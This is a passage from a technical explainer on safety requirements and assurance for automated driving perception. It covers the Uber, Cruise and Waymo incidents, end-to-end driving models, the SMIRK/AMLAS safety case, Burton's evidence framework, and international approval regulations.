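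The industry's main association has also challenged the standard in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The dispute is about whether manufacturers can pass the standard's tests in time, so neither outcome would extend the tests to rain or dusk.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did as the car approached at about 70 km/h.

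| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle again and recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back any response for one second |
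| 0.2 s | It warned the operator and began to slow the car |

The sensors detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, and a car that brakes like the running example would have needed roughly 40 metres to stop. On this approach, the sensors would have met a requirement to report an obstacle at 40 metres.

The perception error was the unstable classification. It mattered because each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its movement. The software therefore repeatedly treated a person who was steadily crossing the road as stationary or newly arrived. The last errors were in planning. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not allow the software to brake at full force merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

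The NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Tests of the existing requirements would have revealed this omission only if a tester happened to stage such a crossing. Uber relied on the operator to handle what the software could not, but she was watching a programme on her phone. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the encounter.

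### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it.

Two perception errors preceded this second movement. The software lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA. It then planned to clear the lane, as Cruise had intended for a minor side impact.

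Clearing the lane is usually a reasonable requirement. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, often because a car had stopped and stayed there. Cruise lacked a condition on when the car may move. A rule such as "after hitting a person, stay still until somebody has confirmed where that person is" does not require perfect tracking, and developers can test it with a dummy. The rule would still have needed a crash detector that identified the impact correctly, or a cautious default for every collision the car cannot interpret. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash.

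According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Although the exact sequence was certainly unusual, it is not unusual for a pedestrian to be lying under or beside a car that has just hit them. An analysis of where the person is after each kind of collision could have identified that possibility.

### Waymo and school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported about 20 further violations, some after Waymo had updated its software in November. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. Violations in Austin continued after the recall, and the NTSB opened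 its own investigation in January 2026.

This case belongs only partly with the other two, since the law already contained the rule and the danger was known. Koopman and Widen's paper, published the year before, lists a case in which a car with its automation switched on injured a child who had got off a school bus. The gap lay between the law and the car's requirements, which have to specify, for example, what the car does when it can see the bus but not the lights, and how it recognises that it may go.

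Perception and planning failures are also harder to separate here. Waymo said the lights and the stop arm were hidden from the car in Atlanta. If so, the perception system lacked the information, but the planner could still have waited because a school bus was standing there. When a car stops for a bus and then drives on while the lights are flashing, either it has stopped detecting the signal or its rule for moving off is wrong, and each fault needs a different repair.

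No federal vehicle standard would have caught the problem. Koopman and Widen describe those standards as tests of specific safety features, mostly for conventional cars, and consider compliance necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Ordinary risk rating can also leave a requirement unwritten, as with the hands-off function rated QM, and a single judgement about frequency can decide the rating. In the ISO 26262 table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard that can cause severe injury but that drivers can normally control receives no safety integrity level if the driving situation is rare, but level A if the situation is of medium frequency.

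### Driving models without an object list

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost frame by frame because the software recorded how it classified Herzberg at each moment. An end-to-end driving model may leave no such record. Developers train it as a whole to turn camera images into a path or into steering and braking, and it does not have to produce a list of objects along the way. If it produces no such list, an assessor lacks the output needed to check several of the requirements for the pedestrian brake.

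| Requirement | Where an assessor checks it in a modular system | In an end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Report a person by the time the car is 23 metres away | The object list | There may be no list |
| Overestimate the distance by at most 1.6 metres (a perception contract) | The estimated distance | There may be no estimate |
| No person who jumps 8 metres between frames | The object list over time | There may be no list |
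| No more than 4 m/s² of braking without a second sensor | The brake command | Unchanged |
| Do not touch the mannequin | The test track | Unchanged |

Regulators' questions can also become meaningless when a model has no object list. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog. The developer of a model without such a list can say only when the car began to slow down.

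Developers can train the same network to produce a second output that shows what it has recognised. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected customers in November 2026. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a single generated view of the surroundings replaces "all of the explicit model signals". This note describes the driver's display, so it does not establish what the driving part of the network uses.

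The same uncertainty affects any second output, such as a screen showing detected pedestrians. The part of the system that drives may not respond to a pedestrian shown on the screen, or may brake correctly for one the screen doesn't show. A tester can investigate the connection between the display and the driving by removing a displayed pedestrian from a recorded scene and checking whether the planned path changes. This test has to be repeated for many scenes, and again after retraining.

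Other developers keep an interface or add a separate check. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving model combines learned internal values with structured information such as objects and road layout, and that a separate layer in the car checks the planned path. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that the system it supplies to Mercedes-Benz runs a conventional safety system alongside an end-to-end model. Both designs give an assessor something to inspect. But the check is limited by its own perception, and it will approve the path if it misses the same backlit pedestrian as the driving model.

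Tesla mainly offers statistics about driving. It says version 15 improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. The release notes do not define a critical intervention, name the version used for comparison or give the distance driven. An intervention also depends on the driver noticing the danger. The same notes list a driver monitor that is less strict in the faster driving profiles. If drivers pay less attention as a result, interventions could fall without any improvement in the driving. The factor of 25 may be correct, but nobody outside Tesla can use it as evidence that a requirement is met.

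Some scores for end-to-end models are even weaker. A common one compares the model's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simple model without camera input could match camera-based planners on this score. Its only inputs were the car's own recent movement and a navigation command, which are enough to predict a few seconds of ordinary driving. A car that cannot perceive its surroundings could therefore be verified as meeting a requirement based on such a score.

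### The case for requirements on behaviour

Losing the object list may matter less than it appears to, because harm to a pedestrian depends on what the car does. Kaul and colleagues found that most detection errors have little effect on driving. A requirement on behaviour also avoids having to define "pedestrian". "Do not hit a solid object that the car could have avoided" would have covered Herzberg whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. In FMVSS 127, NHTSA already prescribes the outcome and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer, so the same tests apply to cars with modular and end-to-end systems.

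This argument is strong on what to require but weaker on how to gather the evidence. Developers of a modular system can test each sensor separately and combine the results, as Werling and colleagues did, which takes far fewer trials than testing the whole car. Developers of a system without intermediate outputs have to observe the rare failures of the whole car, and they learn less from each one. If an end-to-end car hits the mannequin, they know that it braked too late but may be unable to tell whether it failed to recognise the mannequin, misjudged the distance or predicted that the mannequin would stop.

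Requirements on behaviour can also omit things. FMVSS 127 omits rain, and a rule against hitting people does not cover what a robotaxi should do after it has hit someone. Developers are better off stating the requirement for the whole car and keeping some measurable outputs inside the car, provided they can show that the driving depends on those outputs.

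## Judging the whole safety argument

The developers of the pedestrian brake now have requirements, a hazard analysis, design limits, test results and perhaps a runtime monitor. They have to join these into one argument, the safety case, and an assessor has to decide whether it holds. Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the trained part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. They also released the code and data, so outsiders can check their claims.

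### How SMIRK works

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach within 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A guard then rejects any detection where that part of the image differs too much from the training data. If the detection also passes a final plausibility check, the car brakes at full force. After a rejection, the car does not brake and the driver has to respond.

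Borg and colleagues kept the ODD as small as they could, limiting it to a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

Their hazard analysis found two hazards. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can brake, and needless braking as somewhat less severe but almost impossible to control. The "easy to control" rating is doubtful, because automatic emergency braking matters most when the driver has not braked.

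### AMLAS stage by stage

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, which developers repeat as the model changes. It prescribes 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, and each stage ends with an argument that links a claim to its evidence.

| Stage | What the developers must show | What SMIRK's developers offer |
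|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | How the vehicle's hazards and safety requirements relate to the model | One braking requirement, split between the two hazards |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements are a valid refinement of the vehicle's | Numerical limits, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough for those requirements | 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a simple shape, such as a cone |
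| 4. Learning | The type of model and its settings are suitable, and it passes the developers' own tests | A standard detector with about 7.5 million parameters |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on training | Tests by engineers from a company that did not develop the model |
| 6. Deployment | The complete system meets its requirements and copes with the model's predictable errors | 38 driving scenarios, repeated with small random changes, and a log of known errors |

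The first stage of AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned the right requirements to the model. If that analysis overlooked a hazard, the developers can complete all six stages correctly and still have an unsafe car. Borg and colleagues therefore used ISO 21448 for the hazards and AMLAS for the evidence about the model, and found that the two work well together.

### What the guard changed

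The independent testers ran the model on 208,884 new images, first alone and then with the guard.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

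Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The model meets the third one only with the guard, which raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The requirement in the last row allows 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, but the test allowed 3%, and SMIRK passes the test without meeting the requirement as written.

A more serious weakness is that the extra misses mostly involve one human figure. The simulator had only eight figures. The model learned from three of them, and the 208,884 verification images show three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The guard added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the road worker. All the figures went through the same 616 scenes, so each should appear in roughly 31,000 images within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in about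 8% of his images at that distance, more than the 7% the requirement allows across all pedestrians.

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets the limits for them. They do not make the same check for the road worker, although another requirement is that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Koopman and Widen warn of a similar failure, in which a model trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker as a person at all. In SMIRK, the detector usually recognised the road worker, but the guard then rejected him. SMIRK also ignores any object once the guard has rejected it, so a single rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

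The tests of the complete system are more encouraging. SMIRK began to brake in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and did so again when the testers varied the scenarios slightly. But only four of those scenarios included the road worker, which makes eight runs, and eight runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, and the car may have had too little room to stop. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had slowed only to 15.99 m/s when it hit them. With the running example's half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, it would have slowed by about 3 m/s, so an assessor should ask when SMIRK's brakes took effect.

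### What the authors leave open

Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how its safety case would carry over to one, but they expect the evidence about data and deployment to change most. A simulated roadside contains only what somebody puts there, so the model saw very little that was not a pedestrian. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes a single, simpler one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The requirements cover only upright people, so the safety case does not cover a person lying on the road.

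These limits do not make the case a poor one. It would have looked stronger if Borg and colleagues had reported only the overall 3.2%. An outsider can find the problem with the road worker only because they also published results for separate groups, with and without the guard.

### Burton's causal model

Burton offers a four-link model for judging how much each piece of evidence contributes. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leads to an insufficiency in the trained model, such as poor generalisation. Certain inputs then trigger an error, which becomes a safety-related failure if later processing does not catch it. For SMIRK, the cause is a training set without road workers, and the insufficiency is a guard that treats a road worker as unfamiliar.

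Burton sorts evidence into four categories: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors during operation, and improvements to the design. For n classes of error, he writes the argument roughly as

$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\big(E_k \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k \ge DC_k\big)\;\Rightarrow_{ind}\;1-\lambda \ge AC$$

E is a measured property of the model, and VT is its validation target. OT is the share of errors that the car catches during operation, and DC is the share it must catch. On the right, λ is the system's failure rate, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system works correctly. The arrow stands for an inference from evidence, which can be wrong even if every measurement on the left is accurate. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and says that developers should make it as small as possible.

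An incomplete specification lowers confidence because the measurements cover only what the specification requires. SMIRK's results, however good, don't show how it handles people lying down. Burton leaves the completeness of the requirements outside his framework, so the assessor needs a separate argument for it.

Gaps in the data make test results a weaker guide to performance on the road. If 208,884 images show only three human figures, they give a precise estimate of how SMIRK performs on those three but a poor one of how it would perform on anyone else. Evidence can also be too imprecise for the claim it is meant to support, because a lower target failure rate requires a more precise estimate. Twenty-five successful runs could help support a claim that a system succeeds nine times in ten, but not a claim that it succeeds 999 times in 1,000.

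A measure raises confidence only if the property it addresses is connected to a dangerous failure, the method measures that property accurately, and the developers show that the measure reduces the remaining failures. Burton wants them to show this separately for each class of error. SMIRK's guard removed 307 of 330 false detections (93%) within 80 metres, but it makes the system worse for missed pedestrians. Burton's example analysis lists this kind of guard only as a measure against false detections, and proposes a comparison with other sensors to address misses.

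An assessor cannot use the model to determine how much confidence a given set of evidence deserves. Burton illustrates the framework with a small example and does not test whether cases built with it predict failures better. The framework is most useful for finding evidence that has no role in the argument.

### Questions for the assessor

Five questions would reveal many of the weaknesses described so far.

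- Which hazard does this requirement prevent? SMIRK's model must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8. But the radar supplies the movement data for the braking decision, and the camera model only reports whether the object is a pedestrian. It is hard to see what harm a larger error would cause.
- How does this number translate into harm? Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injury. Nor do 7% of missed images show how many people the car would hit, because that depends on whether the misses come in a row.
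- What shows that these failures are independent? SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera respond, so the second sensor protects against needless braking and adds another way to miss somebody. In other designs, the assessor should look for tests in which spray or low sun affects both sensors at once.
- What keeps the car inside its ODD? Koopman and Widen argue that a limit is inadequate unless somebody or something enforces it, including when sudden rain puts the car outside its ODD during a journey. SMIRK's guard first examined the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. The developers then restricted it to the area around the detected object, because it could not otherwise recognise simple shapes. This improved one function of the guard at the expense of another.
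- What happens when experience contradicts the case? The developers should name the measurements they will collect from customers' cars, the values that would prompt action and the person who can stop the function.

### What approval bodies require

Approval bodies increasingly ask for such an argument. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and continue to monitor and report the vehicles' performance. The rules cover systems that carry out the whole driving task, so they would not apply to the pedestrian brake.

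The rules come in two sets because countries belong to different UN agreements. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists as number 185. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

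GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group's co-chair said both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The US emergency braking standard takes almost the opposite approach. A safety case can cover rain and dusk, which that standard leaves out, but the result depends much more on the assessor's judgement. A UN working party has been drafting guidance to help authorities judge safety cases consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

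The January draft required a system to be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Developers still have to turn this standard into a number. Accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches them falls short of the standard. A framework such as BMW's, which starts from the injury rate of all drivers, needs a safety factor large enough to account for those drivers.

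The European Union's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted, that regulation calls for manufacturers to set acceptance criteria and gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative value.

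Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help prepare Britain for automated vehicles.

China supported the UN rules. It belongs to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, so it has to put the rules into effect through its own law. Its industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems in September 2025. In December 2025, the ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars for use on specified roads.

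### Aviation and earth-moving machinery

Aviation has moved more slowly towards approving trained models. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by experts from aviation, rail and car companies, lists seven main challenges for certifying these models, including the difficulty of specifying the intended behaviour. It covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist or work with people, and in November 2025 it began consulting on more formal rules.

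Machinery makers are adapting the car industry's approach. ISO/CD 6135, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026, so its content could change. The draft covers machines at every level of automation and includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it excludes machines that keep learning in use. It also covers existing systems adapted for a new ODD, so an excavator's person detector with a good record in quarries would need a new analysis before it worked on a city street.

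### Monitoring in the field

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further than ISO 21448 on monitoring after sale, because it allows for the possibility that the safety case is still quite uncertain at release. Koopman and Widen say it requires safety performance indicators (measurements of whether the claims in the safety case still hold) and a process for acting on them.

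The developers of the pedestrian brake can turn their limit on needless braking into such an indicator. Suppose 100,000 customers each drive an hour a day. At the tolerable rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, their cars would brake needlessly about 12 times in 30 days. Suppose also that the developers investigate whenever they count 20 or more in a 30-day period. They would then investigate in about 2% of periods if the fleet were at the tolerable rate, and in about 82% of periods if it were at twice that rate.

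This works only if the cars report needless braking that causes no crash. Records limited to crashes that set off airbags would omit nearly all of it. Late reports of pedestrians are harder to count, because a car can't record a pedestrian it hasn't detected. The developers could save the sensor data whenever a driver brakes hard and the model has reported no obstacle, and have people check a sample. That would still leave out encounters in which the driver also saw nobody.

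The indicators should also cover the assumptions behind the calculations. The developers assumed that the sun is low in 5% of encounters. If data from customers' cars show that it is low in 10%, the overall rate of late reports rises from 0.14% to about 0.22%, although the model has not changed.

### When an update reopens the case

After a change, developers need to reassess every claim whose evidence depends on what changed. They can find those claims quickly only if they have recorded the dependencies, as the table does for the pedestrian brake.

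| Change | What the developers have to reconsider |
|---|---|
| They retrain the model | The tests of the model and its monitor, and every failure rate based on them |
| They change the brake controller | The stopping distance, and the number of frames the model has to report a person |
| They change the labelling rules | The training data, and test results that used the old labels |
| The carmaker starts selling the car in a snowier country | The ODD, the triggering conditions and the data requirements |
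| Monitoring reveals an unknown triggering condition | The hazard analysis, and whether cars already sold can keep using the function |

The last change requires no new software. It may require the carmaker to restrict the function before a repair is ready, so the case should list the possible restrictions in advance.

Even a small repair to SMIRK can require further changes and tests. The obvious remedy for the problem with the road worker is to add him to the guard's training data. This would change which inputs the guard treats as familiar, so the developers would have to choose its threshold again and repeat the tests with simple shapes. The simulator's catalogue contains only one road worker, so they would also have no unseen one left for testing. They would have to find or build another before they could claim that the repair works for road workers in general.
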